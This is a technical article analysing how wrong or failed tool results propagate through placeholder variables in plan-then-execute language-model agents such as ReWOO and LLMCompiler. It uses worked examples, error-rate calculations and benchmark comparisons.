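# Error propagation through placeholder variables in plan-then-execute language-model agents

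## How plan-then-execute agents use placeholder variables

A language-model agent is a program that connects a language model to tools such as a web search, a calculator or a database. The model writes the name of a tool and an input for it, and ordinary software makes the call and collects the result. In a step-by-step agent, the model reads each result before it chooses the next action, whereas in a plan-then-execute agent, it writes a multi-step plan before any tool runs, and other components carry out the plan.

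A plan written in advance has to refer to results that do not exist yet, so it uses placeholder variables, names such as `#E1` or `$1` that stand for the result of an earlier step. Just before a step runs, software replaces each placeholder in it with the stored result. This substitution copies text without checking it, so an error message, an empty string or a wrong date enters the next step just as a correct answer would. The error can then propagate to the final answer without any model having judged it.

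### From reading every result to planning ahead

The best-known step-by-step agent is ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is free text in which the model reasons about the task, an action is a tool call, and an observation is the tool's result. Each observation is added to the context, the text that the model reads before it writes more.

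Yao and colleagues' main tool for answering questions was a small Wikipedia interface. A search for an existing title returned the first five sentences of the page, and a search for a missing title returned five similar titles, from which the model could pick another. In a sample of failed runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, they attributed 23% of the failures to searches that returned nothing or nothing useful. Because the model reads each result before its next step, it can notice a failed search, though it may still handle it badly. Ordinary tool use with current Claude models follows the same order. According to Anthropic, which makes them, the model emits a call, the developer's application runs it, and the output goes back to the model with the next request.

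*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), short for "reasoning without observation", removed the observations from the loop. Its planner is a language model that receives the question, a description of each tool and a few sample plans. For each step, the planner writes a sentence explaining the step and assigns a tool call to an `#E` variable. Workers run the calls and fill the variables with the results. The solver, also a language model, then receives the question, all the plan sentences and all the results, and writes the answer.

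Xu and colleagues describe an `#E` variable as storing "presumably correct evidence". The planner finishes before any evidence exists, so it cannot check that presumption. The solver's prompt includes a warning to use the evidence with caution, which Xu and colleagues found improved results. A model can also read a result before the solver does, because one of ReWOO's tools is itself a language model. The planner often follows a Wikipedia search with a request for this tool to pull one name out of the page. But the request covers only the extraction, and the tool has no way to send the plan back for changes.

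Substitution takes little code. *Reasoning without Observation*, a tutorial from the open-source agent software maker LangChain, reimplements ReWOO in a few dozen lines. A pattern-matching rule splits the planner's text into steps. Before each call, a two-line loop replaces every variable name in the tool input with its stored result. The program has already converted each result to plain text, and the loop doesn't check whether any of them look wrong. Because the loop matches names literally, in a plan of more than ten steps it would find `#E1` inside `#E10` and insert the wrong result.

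### One question from plan to answer

Take the question of how old the director of the 2016 film *Doctor Strange* was when it came out. Suppose the agent has a calculator and a search tool that returns short answers. In ReWOO's notation, the planner might write:

```
Plan: Find out who directed the film.
#E1 = Google[director of the 2016 film Doctor Strange]
Plan: Find the director's birth year.
#E2 = Google[birth year of #E1]
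Plan: Subtract the birth year from the release year.
#E3 = Calculator[2016 - #E2]
```

No tool has run yet, and the planner's work is over. When every call succeeds, the steps go as follows.

| Step | Before substitution | After substitution | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `director of the 2016 film Doctor Strange` | no change | `Scott Derrickson` |
| 2 | `birth year of #E1` | `birth year of Scott Derrickson` | `1966` |
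| 3 | `2016 - #E2` | `2016 - 1966` | `50` |

The solver reads the question, the three plan sentences and the three results, and answers that the director was 50. Subtracting the years gives the right age here because Derrickson's birthday is in July and the film opened in the autumn. With ReWOO's own Wikipedia tool, which returns a passage, the planner would normally add an extraction step after each search.

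The planner never received the name or the year. Step 2 depends on step 1 only through the words that software pasted into step 2's query, and step 3 would have subtracted any number that step 2 supplied.

### Parallel steps in LLMCompiler

LangChain's version of ReWOO runs its steps one after another, even when they don't depend on each other. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLMCompiler, which runs independent steps in parallel. Its planner numbers the steps and refers to earlier results as `$1`, `$2` and so on. The planner's instructions require every input to be either a constant or such a reference, and the plan to let as many steps as possible run in parallel.

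The references define a dependency graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that uses its result. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with a question about how much Microsoft's market value must grow to exceed Apple's. Steps `$1` and `$2` look up the two values. Neither step uses the other's result, so both searches can start at once, while `$3`, the calculation, waits for both. As soon as a step's inputs exist, a component named the Task Fetching Unit replaces the placeholders with them and hands the step to the Executor, which does the same job as ReWOO's workers. Kim and colleagues note that the unit can use a simple queue, without a language model.

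For *N* independent steps, a ReAct agent takes *N* rounds of model time plus the time for *N* tool calls. LLMCompiler takes its planning time, plus the time for the slowest single call, plus the time to write the answer. It ran 3.74 times as fast as ReAct on film recommendation questions that need eight separate searches, and 1.8 times as fast on HotpotQA questions that compare two things. The *Doctor Strange* plan would gain nothing, because each step depends on the one before it. Kim and colleagues handled the chained questions in HotpotQA by writing a new plan after the first search, rather than using one plan with placeholders.

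Kim and colleagues' best test of substitution is ParallelQA, a set of 113 questions in which calculations depend on earlier searches. GPT-4 generated the questions to their criteria, and people labeled them afterward. With GPT-4 Turbo as the model, LLMCompiler got 89.4% right and ReAct 89.1%, and LLMCompiler took less than half the time. A plan written before any search results come back can evidently match one written step by step when the tools work. But they chose questions that the first paragraph of a Wikipedia page can answer, to exclude failures caused by unsuccessful searches. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a search goes wrong.

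### Why designers accept planning blind

The main argument in 2023 was cost. Providers bill by the token, a word or fragment of a word, and a step-by-step agent sends the same tokens many times over. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each new call has to include the question, the instructions, the sample solutions and everything that has happened so far. In slightly simplified notation, Xu and colleagues count the input tokens for a task of *k* steps as

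$$\text{ReAct:}\quad k\,(q+c+s)+\sum_{i<k}(k-i)\,r_i$$

$$\text{ReWOO:}\quad \approx 2\,(q+c)+s+\sum_{i\le k}e_i$$

The numbers of tokens in the question, the instructions and the sample solutions are *q*, *c* and *s*. For step *i*, *r* is the total number of tokens in ReAct's thought, action and observation, and *e* is the total in ReWOO's plan sentence and evidence.

ReAct sends the question, instructions and samples *k* times. It resends the first step's text with each of the *k* − 1 later calls, the second step's text with *k* − 2 calls, and so on. ReWOO makes two main calls, one to the planner and one to the solver, and sends each step's text once. If every step is 200 tokens long, the last term for a five-step task is 2,000 tokens in ReAct and 1,000 in ReWOO. For twenty steps, it is 38,000 tokens in ReAct and 4,000 in ReWOO. The formulas leave out calls to the language-model tool, which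 the experiments counted.

In a 2023 test on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, ReAct used an average of 9,795 tokens per question and ReWOO used 1,986. Much of the difference came from the six sample solutions, which included long Wikipedia observations and which ReAct sent again at every step. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions for which each agent got one sample, ReAct averaged 1,686 tokens and ReWOO 1,287, so the size of the saving depends heavily on the prompt.

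ReWOO, the cheaper agent, was also about as accurate as ReAct. On HotpotQA, a GPT-4 grader marked 42.4% of ReWOO's answers correct and 40.8% of ReAct's, although ReAct led by 32.2% to 30.4% when answers had to match the reference exactly. One explanation is that intermediate results can distract a model. In the film recommendation test, Kim and colleagues found that ReAct stopped before searching for all eight films in about 85% of cases, whereas LLMCompiler completed the searches in 99%. A planner that never sees tool output is also easier to train. Xu and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 plans, and it planned as well as the far larger GPT-3.5 on three question sets.

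Plan-then-execute breaks down when the planner doesn't know where things are. In one simulated household task, the agent must put a vase in a safe, in a room with two dozen drawers, shelves and cabinets. Because the planner cannot look around, it has to write a plan that covers every place the vase might be.

### Earlier and current forms

Numbered references of this kind are older than tool-using agents. *Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) introduced BREAK, a dataset of 83,978 questions that people had broken into simple steps, with `#1` or `#2` standing for earlier answers. One question asks for the daughter's name in a sitcom featuring the actor who played Professor Sprout in the Harry Potter films. The first step finds the actor, the second finds the sitcom in which `#1` played a mother, and the third finds the daughter's name in `#2`. A program named BREAKRC ran such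 steps in order and substituted each answer into the next question. For questions about text, Wolfson and colleagues merged some steps to shorten the chain, because giving each fragment separately to a reading model raises the chance of error.

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) chained single questions into about 25,000 longer ones. To find who succeeded the first president of Namibia, for example, a system first has to identify Sam Nujoma, then find who succeeded him. In the released decompositions, the placeholder `#i` stands for the answer to step *i*, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still replaces it with the model's own answer to that step. Trivedi and colleagues also show that if a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *k* steps right with probability at most *p* to the power *k*. At 90% per step,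 the upper limit for three steps is about 73%.

One of their systems had a safeguard that ReWOO lacks. On an extended version of the dataset, in which half the questions have no answer in the paragraphs supplied, the system predicted at every step whether the paragraphs were sufficient, and treated a question as answerable only if every step passed. It is not always clear whether the agent designers knew this work. Kim and colleagues cite BREAK among earlier methods for breaking questions down, but BREAK does not appear in ReWOO's reference list, so the shared `#` may be a coincidence.

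Some current agents write the plan as a program. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* describes how Claude writes Python code that calls tools as functions. The code pauses at each call, the developer's application supplies the result, and the code resumes with that result in an ordinary variable. Only the final output enters the model's context. In one example, a script checks the expenses of 20 employees and returns only those who exceeded their budgets.

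A Python variable here serves the same purpose as `#E1`, but the script can also test a result or catch an error if Claude wrote the test in advance. Claude also reads the script's output before continuing, which places the arrangement between the two kinds of agent. The cost argument still applies, but it is weaker. Anthropic reports 38% fewer billed input tokens on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On customer-service tasks with one or two sequential calls per turn, the feature raised costs by about 8%. The documentation lists the feature as a weak fit for tasks where each call depends on the model's reasoning about the previous result.

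### Three kinds of bad result

An explicit failure is a tool call that visibly fails, for example with an error code or a timeout. A typical message, from Anthropic's documentation, is "Error: Query timeout - table lock exceeded 30 seconds".

A silent failure, which some papers call an implicit failure, is a call that appears to succeed but returns a wrong value. Kim and colleagues report that LLMCompiler's math tool sometimes mishandled unit conversions, which can produce a well-formed but wrong number.

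An irrelevant result may be true, but it lacks the information the step was meant to find. Xu and colleagues describe plans that retrieve a person's Wikipedia entry and then prompt the language-model tool for the person's age, which the retrieved text does not give.

How a failure is classified depends partly on who or what reads the result. When ReWOO's Wikipedia tool has no page for a title, it returns "Could not find" and a list of similar titles. A person would recognize an explicit failure, but the substitution code handles the message like any other string. Code can also turn one kind of failure into another. A sample script in Anthropic's documentation fetches a server log and counts the lines that contain `ERROR` in capitals. If the log tool returned the timeout message above as plain text, the script would find no matches, and Claude would receive a count of 0 errors.

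## How a bad tool result travels through a plan

The *Doctor Strange* plan is short enough that we can trace a bad result through every step. Suppose the first search fails in one of three ways. It could time out and return an error message, return a passage about the film's lead actor, or return "Sam Raimi", who directed the 2022 sequel. The tool replies below are hypothetical, but the substitution follows ReWOO's rule.

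| | Error message | Page about the wrong person | Plausible wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `#E1` | `Error: request timed out` | `Benedict Cumberbatch (born 19 July 1976) is an English actor who plays Doctor Strange.` | `Sam Raimi` |
| Step 2 receives | `birth year of Error: request timed out` | `birth year of Benedict Cumberbatch (born 19 July 1976) is an English actor who plays Doctor Strange.` | `birth year of Sam Raimi` |
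| `#E2` | `No evidence found` | `1976` | `1959` |
| Step 3 receives | `2016 - No evidence found` | `2016 - 1976` | `2016 - 1959` |
| `#E3` | `Error: invalid expression` | `40` | `57` |

After the timeout, the solver receives three useless results. It can decline to answer, or it can answer from what the model remembers about the film. This is the easiest failure to notice, but it may become harder to notice because search engines usually return something. A search for `birth year of Error: request timed out` could return a page that contains a year. The calculator would then produce a number, and only `#E1` would show that anything had failed.

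In the other two runs, every tool after the first search does its job correctly. Cumberbatch really was 40 when the film came out. The solver has one clue, because the plan asked for a director and the first result describes an actor. With Raimi, it has none:

```
Plan: Find out who directed the film.
Evidence: Sam Raimi
Plan: Find the director's birth year.
Evidence: 1959
Plan: Subtract the birth year from the release year.
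Evidence: 57
```

A model could notice the error only if it already knew who directed the film, in which case it had little need for the search. The plan sentences make the error even harder to notice. The planner wrote "Find the director's birth year" before any year had been found, so the sentence labels 1959 as the director's birth year whether or not it is. LangChain's version of ReWOO gives the solver slightly more information by showing each result beside the completed query. After a timeout, the solver would at least see `birth year of Error: request timed out`.

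### What the planner takes for granted

The query `birth year of #E1` makes sense only if `#E1` is a person's name, and it helps only if that person directed the film. The plan depends on both conditions but includes neither in a form that software could test. Some of the sample runs in Xu and colleagues' appendix show what happens when such a condition isn't met.

In one example, a user asks for a logo. The planner's first step draws a sketch, and its second step is `Draw[Enhance #E1 to make it look more professional.]`. The planner evidently expected `#E1` to be a picture, but the drawing tool saved the picture to a file and returned a status message. The second request therefore became "Enhance Drawing saved to my_pic.png to make it look more professional." The tool returned "No evidence found", and the solver's answer consisted of the status message and the planner's unfinished instruction.

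In another run, the user wanted to ask the computer scientist Yann LeCun whether he was hiring teaching assistants. The plan was to search for his email address and put the result directly into the address field of an email tool. The search returned "@lecun.org. @fb.com. @courant.nyu.edu.", three domains with no name in front of them. The tool still reported "email sent" to the solver, although the message, signed "[Name]", is very unlikely to have reached him.

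Retrying the logo request would not fix it, because the same malformed text would go out again. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *SHIELDA* that error handling in agents tends to treat the failed call and miss the planning mistake that caused it. Their review of 55 studies lists 36 types of exception. Three of these occur in the logo run, namely bad tool output, broken dependencies between tasks and error propagation.

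### Pasting a whole text or one field

The damage from substitution depends partly on how much text it copies. In LangChain's version, a stored search result contains web addresses and excerpts from several pages, and any later step that mentions `#E1` receives all of it. For the language-model tool, the code stores the whole response object as text, including metadata.

The alternative is to extract one typed field. The search step would have to return a record such as `{"director": "Scott Derrickson"}`, and the next step would refer only to the `director` field. Agentle4j's *Changelog* describes such references, written `$ref:step_id.field.nested`, for a small Java agent library. With such references, a missing field is an explicit failure. Types also allow simple tests. For example, if `#E2` must be a whole number between 1850 and 2016, ordinary code can reject `No evidence found` before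 the subtraction.

NVIDIA includes a ReWOO agent in its NeMo Agent Toolkit. According to *nat.agent.rewoo_agent.agent*, NVIDIA's code reference for version 1.4, the agent's substitution function accepts structured records as well as plain text. But the record for each step's tool call holds only the placeholder, the tool and the tool's input, with no entry for what the result should look like.

Type checks test the form of a result, so they would miss the errors in the *Doctor Strange* runs, where both wrong people have well-formed names and plausible birth years. Extracting a field can also remove evidence of a mistake. The passage about Cumberbatch includes the words "English actor", which a later reader could notice, but the extracted field contains only `Benedict Cumberbatch`. Keeping the passage alongside the field would be safer, because the solver or a validation check could compare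 them.

### How a language model can hide a gap

In ReWOO, the language-model tool usually does the extraction. It can return a value even when the text it received doesn't contain one.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the agent must identify who made the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Polito. The first step fetched Polito's Wikipedia entry, which lists *The Rocketeer*, *The Crow* and several other films but doesn't mention comics. The second step used the language model to identify the 1989 comic from that entry. The model returned "The Rocketeer," but the correct comic was *The Crow*, by James O'Barr. The third step looked up the wrong film, the fourth correctly extracted the name of its creator, and the agent answered "Dave Stevens." ReAct made the same mistake even though it read the entry before choosing its next search, so having a model read each result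 before choosing the next step does not guarantee that an agent will avoid such errors.

Sometimes the model fills the gap correctly. Another question asks who featured on Melanie C's single "Never Be the Same Again" and died in a car accident in 2002. The Wikipedia search for the singer failed, so the model's context was a "Could not find" message and a list of similar titles. It still correctly named Lisa "Left Eye" Lopes, an answer that must have come from its training. The name stored in `#E2` looks exactly like one copied from a page, as a wrong guess would have.

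A model can also introduce an error when the search result is correct. For a question about the 2023 State of the Union address, the search returned a passage congratulating Chuck Schumer on another term as Senate Majority Leader. In the next step, the model had to summarize how his role differed from Mitch McConnell's, and it swapped their roles.

The solver can also fill gaps in the tool results. In LangChain's printed run, the task is to find the hometown of the 2024 Australian Open men's champion. The search results describe Jannik Sinner's victory but never mention where he comes from, and the solver answers "San Candido, Italy". That is Sinner's birthplace, so anyone who checked only the answer would conclude that the search had worked. One remedy is to tell the model to return a fixed phrase such as `NOT FOUND` when the text lacks the value. Code can then test for that phrase, though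 this works only if the model follows the instruction.

### Which steps a bad result can reach

A bad result can affect every step that depends on it, directly or through other steps, but no others. The dependency graph shows which steps these are. In a chain of five steps, a bad first result can affect all four later steps, while a bad fifth result goes only to the solver. In LLMCompiler's comparison of Microsoft and Apple, a wrong value for Microsoft doesn't affect the Apple search, but the answer is still wrong because the calculation uses both values.

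An error in one branch of a plan doesn't affect the answer if the answer doesn't depend on that branch. The plan for the email to LeCun also looked up the user's location and the current time, but the email step used neither, so errors in those lookups could not have changed the message sent.

A later step can also keep an error from affecting the answer by discarding detail. If the question had been whether the director was over 45, Raimi's age (57) would have given the same answer as Derrickson's (50), but Cumberbatch's (40) would not have.

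The graph contains only the arrows that the planner wrote, which may not be the ones the plan needs. In the Melanie C run, the third step fetched Lopes's Wikipedia entry, which describes the fatal crash. The fourth step should have used that entry, but the planner wrote `Did #E2 die in a car accident in 2002? Given context: #E2`. The model therefore received Lopes's name twice but not the entry, and it answered "Yes." from memory. The missing arrow would also have kept any error in the entry from reaching the fourth step.

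ReWOO's solver reads every result, including those that no other step uses. This means it can keep an error out of the answer, but it can also pick up errors that would otherwise have had no effect. In Xu and colleagues' stock-tip run, the user asked only what to buy, but the planner also passed the recommendation to a trading tool. The tool returned "No evidence found", and the solver ignored this and reported the recommendation. It could do so because the failure was visible and the recommendation came from an earlier step, which the failed call could not affect.

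If the bad result is the only source of the answer, the solver can abstain or answer from the model's memory. A second search for the same fact would give the solver another result to compare, but it requires an extra tool call, and two searches that draw on the same faulty page will return the same error. The solver also runs last, so if an earlier step has already sent an email to the wrong address, the solver can at most report the mistake.

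### How errors add up over five steps

Take a plan of five steps, each of which returns a correct result 90% of the time when its inputs are correct. Assume that the steps fail independently, that the answer needs all five, and that neither a later step nor the solver notices or undoes an error. The chance of a clean run is

$$0.9^5 = 0.590$$

so 59.0% of runs are correct and 41.0% are silently wrong. Under these assumptions the shape of the graph makes no difference, since any bad result spoils the answer.

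Now add a validation check after every step. It catches 80% of bad results and, for the moment, never rejects a good one. Half of the results it catches can be repaired, for instance by another search, and the other half halt the run. Of the 10% of results that are bad at each step, 4 percentage points are repaired, 4 halt the run and 2 slip through. That leaves 94% of results correct after the check, and 96% of steps let the run continue. Over five steps,

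$$P(\text{correct}) = 0.94^5 = 0.734$$

$$P(\text{silently wrong}) = 0.96^5 - 0.94^5 = 0.081$$

$$P(\text{halted}) = 1 - 0.96^5 = 0.185$$

The check raises the share of correct runs by about 14 points. It has a larger effect on silent errors, which fall from 41% to 10% of the runs that produce an answer.

Real checks also reject good results. Suppose half of these false alarms clear on a second attempt and the other half stop the run.

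| Check after each step | Correct | Silently wrong | Halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Catches 80% of bad results, no false alarms | 73.4% | 8.1% | 18.5% |
| Catches 80%, rejects 5% of good results | 65.0% | 7.4% | 27.6% |
| Catches 80%, rejects 10% of good results | 57.4% | 6.7% | 35.9% |
| Catches 60%, no false alarms | 69.6% | 16.3% | 14.1% |

At a false-alarm rate of about 9%, the check yields no more correct answers than having no check. It may still be worth having, because it replaces most of the wrong answers with halted runs. This depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Halting is a nuisance in a film quiz but welcome when the agent is about to send a payment to the wrong account.

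The weakest assumption is that steps fail independently. If one unreliable search service causes most of the failures, bad results will cluster in the same runs. When each of the five steps has a 10% error rate, 90% of runs are clean if the steps all succeed or fail together, but only 50% are if no two steps ever fail in the same run. So for a given error rate per step, clustering increases the share of clean runs in an unchecked plan.

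The main concern is correlation between the errors and the check. An average catch rate of 80% could mean that the check catches every error message but only 60% of plausible wrong values, if the two are equally common. On a task where all the bad results are plausible wrong values, the last row of the table applies, and silent errors double. Repeated checks may not help much either. If five results in a run are bad, five independent checks would miss all of them about 0.03% of the time, but five checks with the same blind spot would miss all of them 20% of the time. A shared blind spot is likely when the check uses the same language model as the worker, because both may produce the same wrong fact. Repairs have this problem too, because searching the same index again will often return Raimi again.

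### What software does when a tool fails

LangChain's ReWOO example, written for its agent framework LangGraph, has no retries and no error handler around the tool call. If the search function raises an exception, the run stops. If the function returns the error as text, the code stores that text and pastes it into the next step.

The example raises an error if a plan names any tool other than `Google` or `LLM`. The sample plan in its prompt uses `WolframAlpha` and `Calculator`, so a planner that copied the sample too closely would halt the run. But the example raises no error when a tool's input is empty. The pattern that splits the plan into steps requires some text between the brackets, so it would skip a step such as ReWOO's `Location[]`, and the next tool would receive the literal characters `#E1`. This is tutorial code, and production systems may well handle errors better.

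For version 1.2, NVIDIA's *ReWOO Agent* lists no setting for tool errors, although *nat.agent.base*, the reference for code that the toolkit's agents share, already describes a function that retries a failed call up to three times by default. For version 1.3, *ReWOO Agent* adds two options. `tool_call_max_retries` sets the number of retries and defaults to 3. `raise_tool_call_error` defaults to true, so a failed call raises an exception. If a developer sets it to false, the agent puts the error message in the tool's response and passes it to the next tool.

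NVIDIA's *Configure the ReWOO Agent*, for version 1.5, keeps both defaults and warns that the agent "cannot easily adapt to unexpected tool failures". NVIDIA's summary of version 1.8.0, the newest release, mentions no change to the ReWOO agent. The documentation describes the exception as immediate but also refers to retries "before raising a tool call error", so presumably the agent retries first.

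With the default settings, NVIDIA's agent would retry the *Doctor Strange* search after a timeout and stop if it kept failing. Neither setting affects the runs with Cumberbatch and Raimi, because the tool call succeeds in both. NVIDIA's sample configurations also let one ReWOO agent use another as a tool, so a wrong final answer from the inner agent would enter the outer plan as a successful result.

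Step-by-step agents often have the opposite default. NVIDIA's *Configure the Responses API and Agent* describes another agent in the same toolkit, which returns tool errors to the model so that the model can recover. LangChain's *tool retry* lets developers choose whether the agent stops or continues with the error details in a message after the retries run out. Continuing is the default in version 1.5.0 of LangChain's JavaScript library. This is reasonable when a model reads the message next, but in a placeholder plan the message often goes to a search engine or a calculator, as part of an input such as `birth year of Error: request timed out`.

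Software can also use the dependency graph to cancel only the steps that need the failed result and let the rest finish. Agentle4j lists a similar feature called "fail-forward" error handling. In the Microsoft and Apple example, a failed search for Microsoft's value would cancel the calculation, but the agent could still report Apple's.

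## Direct tests of plan-then-execute agents with failing tools

In the 2023 paper that introduced ReWOO, Xu and colleagues tested tool failure directly by making every tool call return "No evidence found." They ran ReWOO and the step-by-step agent ReAct on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5 Turbo. ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 0, and ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReAct used about 9% more tokens than with working tools, while ReWOO used about 6% fewer, presumably because the stock phrase is shorter than a Wikipedia passage.

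Xu and colleagues concluded that agents like ReAct are "highly fragile" when tools fail and that ReWOO is "relatively robust". They attribute ReAct's fragility to a loop they saw in its runs. When one tool fails, ReAct often tries another, and when that fails too, it returns to the first, until it reaches GPT-3.5's 4,096-token limit. ReWOO cannot loop this way because its plan has a fixed number of steps and its solver answers once at the end, regardless of what evidence the tools returned.

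The claim is still in circulation. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) lists "improved robustness under tool failures" among ReWOO's reported advantages.

### What the test measured

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 37.8% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no tools at all. ReWOO scored less than 5 points higher than this with working tools and almost 25 points lower with useless evidence. In a total outage, ReWOO did better than ReAct, but asking the model directly would have been more accurate than using either agent.

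The solver's instructions, which are to solve the task "according to provided Evidence above" and to answer "with no extra words", may explain part of the loss. A model that follows them could reasonably reply that there is no evidence. Xu and colleagues report only accuracy, under which such a reply scores the same as a wrong answer, so some of ReWOO's lost points may be abstentions, which would be the right response in many applications.

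ReAct's score of zero probably reflects how its runs ended more than what the model knew. The same model could answer over a third of the questions from memory, so ReAct would presumably have got some right if software had made it answer before stopping. Looping up to the token limit doesn't fully explain the zero. A failed step adds little text, so filling the context would take many calls and should have multiplied ReAct's token use, but it rose by only 9%. A cap on the number of steps may have ended many of the runs.

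When every tool failed, ReAct also lost its main advantage, the ability to try another route. In one of the paper's sample runs, Wolfram Alpha, a computation service, could not answer a physics question, so ReAct worked out the speed with the calculator instead. On HotpotQA, the agents had only Wikipedia and the language-model tool, and both tools returned the stock phrase. ReWOO also lost a means of recovery, because its language-model tool could no longer make up for a failed search as it had in the Melanie C run.

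The biggest limitation is that no error could propagate from one tool call to the next. Every tool returned the same phrase whatever its input, so the text substituted into step 2 did not affect that step's result. For an error to propagate, a later tool must work properly on a bad input, as when a search for Sam Raimi's birth year correctly returns 1959. The test measures how the solver performs when all its evidence is openly missing, but not how it performs when one plausible wrong value appears among several good ones.

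### A hundred failed runs from each agent

Xu and colleagues also read 100 failed HotpotQA runs from each agent, this time with the tools working normally, and gave each run one or more labels. "Tool inefficacy" means the Wikipedia search did not retrieve relevant information. "Missed answer" means the reasoning and tool results were right but the model still failed to reach the correct answer.

| Label | ReAct | ReWOO |
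|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | 76 | 51 |
| Tool inefficacy | 20 | 29 |
| Token limit reached | 18 | 0 |
| Missed answer | 3 | 11 |
| Ambiguous question | 17 | 17 |

The columns add up to 134 and 108 because labels overlap. The numbers are shares of failed runs, not of all runs. ReAct failed on 59.2% of questions and ReWOO on 57.6%, so ineffective searches affected roughly 12% of all ReAct runs and 17% of all ReWOO runs. With samples of 100, the gap between 20 and 29 for ineffective searches could easily be due to chance, but the gap in bad reasoning is too large for that.

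One would expect an agent that cannot search again to have more trouble with searches. Xu and colleagues trace some of ReWOO's failures to "incorrect expectations" in the plan, such as the assumption that a person's Wikipedia entry will give their age.

But the labels don't record where a failure began, so the table cannot show how many of either agent's wrong answers started with a bad tool response. Xu and colleagues say that such a response easily ruins ReAct's reasoning, so some of the 76 runs with bad reasoning may have started with a bad search.

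In 11 of ReWOO's 100 failures, the solver reached the wrong conclusion from good evidence, so it may not reliably catch bad results. Xu and colleagues suggest that a better prompt or a worked example would help.

### Irrelevant evidence and unnecessary tools

The prompt already includes a warning to use evidence "with caution" because long evidence may contain irrelevant information. Xu and colleagues say this warning improved results, and they attribute the improvement to the model's own reasoning, which lets the solver answer simple questions unaided and partly make up for mistakes by the planner or workers. They don't compare scores with and without the warning, so the size of the effect is unknown. The warning is also about irrelevant text, not false text, so it doesn't cover a short, relevant value such as `1959` for the director's birth year, even if it is wrong.

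Using tools can lower accuracy even when nobody deliberately breaks them. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 80.6% right on its own, but only 66.6% as part of ReWOO and 59.4% as part of ReAct. Results like these led Xu and colleagues to test whether extra tools do harm. Starting from the two-tool HotpotQA setup, they added one tool at a time to each agent. A powerful tool such as Google search helped for a while, but accuracy generally fell for both agents as the number of tools grew.

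Xu and colleagues then examined 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools and incorrectly with seven. In 17 of them, the agent had misused a tool, for example by searching for a celebrity on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. A call like that can succeed and return an irrelevant result. The test doesn't show that placeholder plans suffer more from such calls than step-by-step agents do, because they picked only questions on which ReWOO had got worse and gave no matching count for ReAct.

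### Later comparisons that include ReWOO

Three later papers compare ReWOO with step-by-step agents on newer models: *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025), *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026). All three score the agents on whole tasks. None isolates error propagation by changing one tool result while leaving the rest of the run alone.

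| Source | Benchmark | Model | ReWOO | Step-by-step agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasternak and colleagues | PROBE, choice of action | GPT-5-mini | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Yue and colleagues | ToolBench | GPT-4.1 | 37.0% | 34.1% |
| Yue and colleagues | API-Bank | GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | ToolSandbox | gpt-oss-20b | 54.1% | 52.3% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | ComplexFuncBench | gpt-oss-20b | 46.4% | 47.6% |
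| Shrestha and colleagues | BFCL multi-turn | gpt-oss-20b | 33.5% | 34.0% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | τ²-bench retail | gpt-oss-20b | 44.7% | 47.4% |

PROBE consists of 1,000 simulated office tasks. Each includes about 80 emails, calendar events and other documents, a few of which reveal a hidden problem. The agent has to find those documents, describe the problem, choose the right one of about 25 actions, and fill in its details. ReWOO scored highest of the three agents tested at choosing the action, but far below GPT-5, which scored 0.40 with all the documents in its context instead of search tools.

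Pasternak and colleagues say that the agents' weak retrieval "cascaded through the pipeline". They may be right, but they did not test this by injecting faults, and one of their results fits the explanation poorly. ReWOO scored 0.01 for describing the problem and 0.11 for the action, so it must sometimes have chosen the right action without a correct description. An error at one stage therefore did not always spoil the next. ReWOO's lead also does not show that it handles bad results better, because its searches were more selective to begin with. About 27% of the documents it selected were relevant, compared with 8% for ReAct, although ReAct found a larger share of all the relevant documents.

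ReWOO's lead on ToolBench, a set of 765 tasks that use real-world software interfaces, depends on how the scores are averaged. Yue and colleagues give equal weight to three groups of 474, 230 and 61 tasks, and ReWOO's largest lead is in the smallest group. If every task counts equally, the two methods are effectively tied, with ReAct at 38.0% and ReWOO at 37.7%. The API-Bank test has only 50 tasks, of which ReWOO completed six and ReAct ten.

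Both agents in that comparison could use only tools retrieved in advance. When Yue and colleagues let ReAct look for new tools during the run, its ToolBench average rose from 34.1% to 53.0%. They attribute such gaps to retrieval errors that an agent cannot correct once its tool set is fixed. This is evidence that early mistakes can last, but it concerns a poor choice of tools rather than a wrong value in `#E1`.

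Shrestha and colleagues compared ReWOO with a plain agent that calls tools in a loop until it replies. Their four benchmarks include travel bookings and a simulated shop whose customers want to change or return orders. ReWOO's scores stayed within 2.7 points of the plain agent's, and it used 14% to 26% fewer tokens on the three benchmarks with published token counts.

However, Shrestha and colleagues tested a modified version of ReWOO. Its planner could write a new plan after a tool error or missing evidence, up to twice per user turn. A plan could also include a step that asked the user a question or declined the request. They added that step because some of the tasks lack a needed tool or piece of information, and the original design could not succeed on them. The near-tie therefore shows how ReWOO performs with some means of recovery, which respond only to failures the system detects.

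A plan-first agent can also do badly for other reasons. In the same experiments, an adapted LLMCompiler, which also re-plans, scored 7 to 17 points below the plain agent on every benchmark except ToolSandbox. Shrestha and colleagues link its lower success rates to malformed output from its language-model components, incorrect tool arguments and turns that ended too early. A low overall score is therefore weak evidence of error propagation unless someone has looked at the runs.

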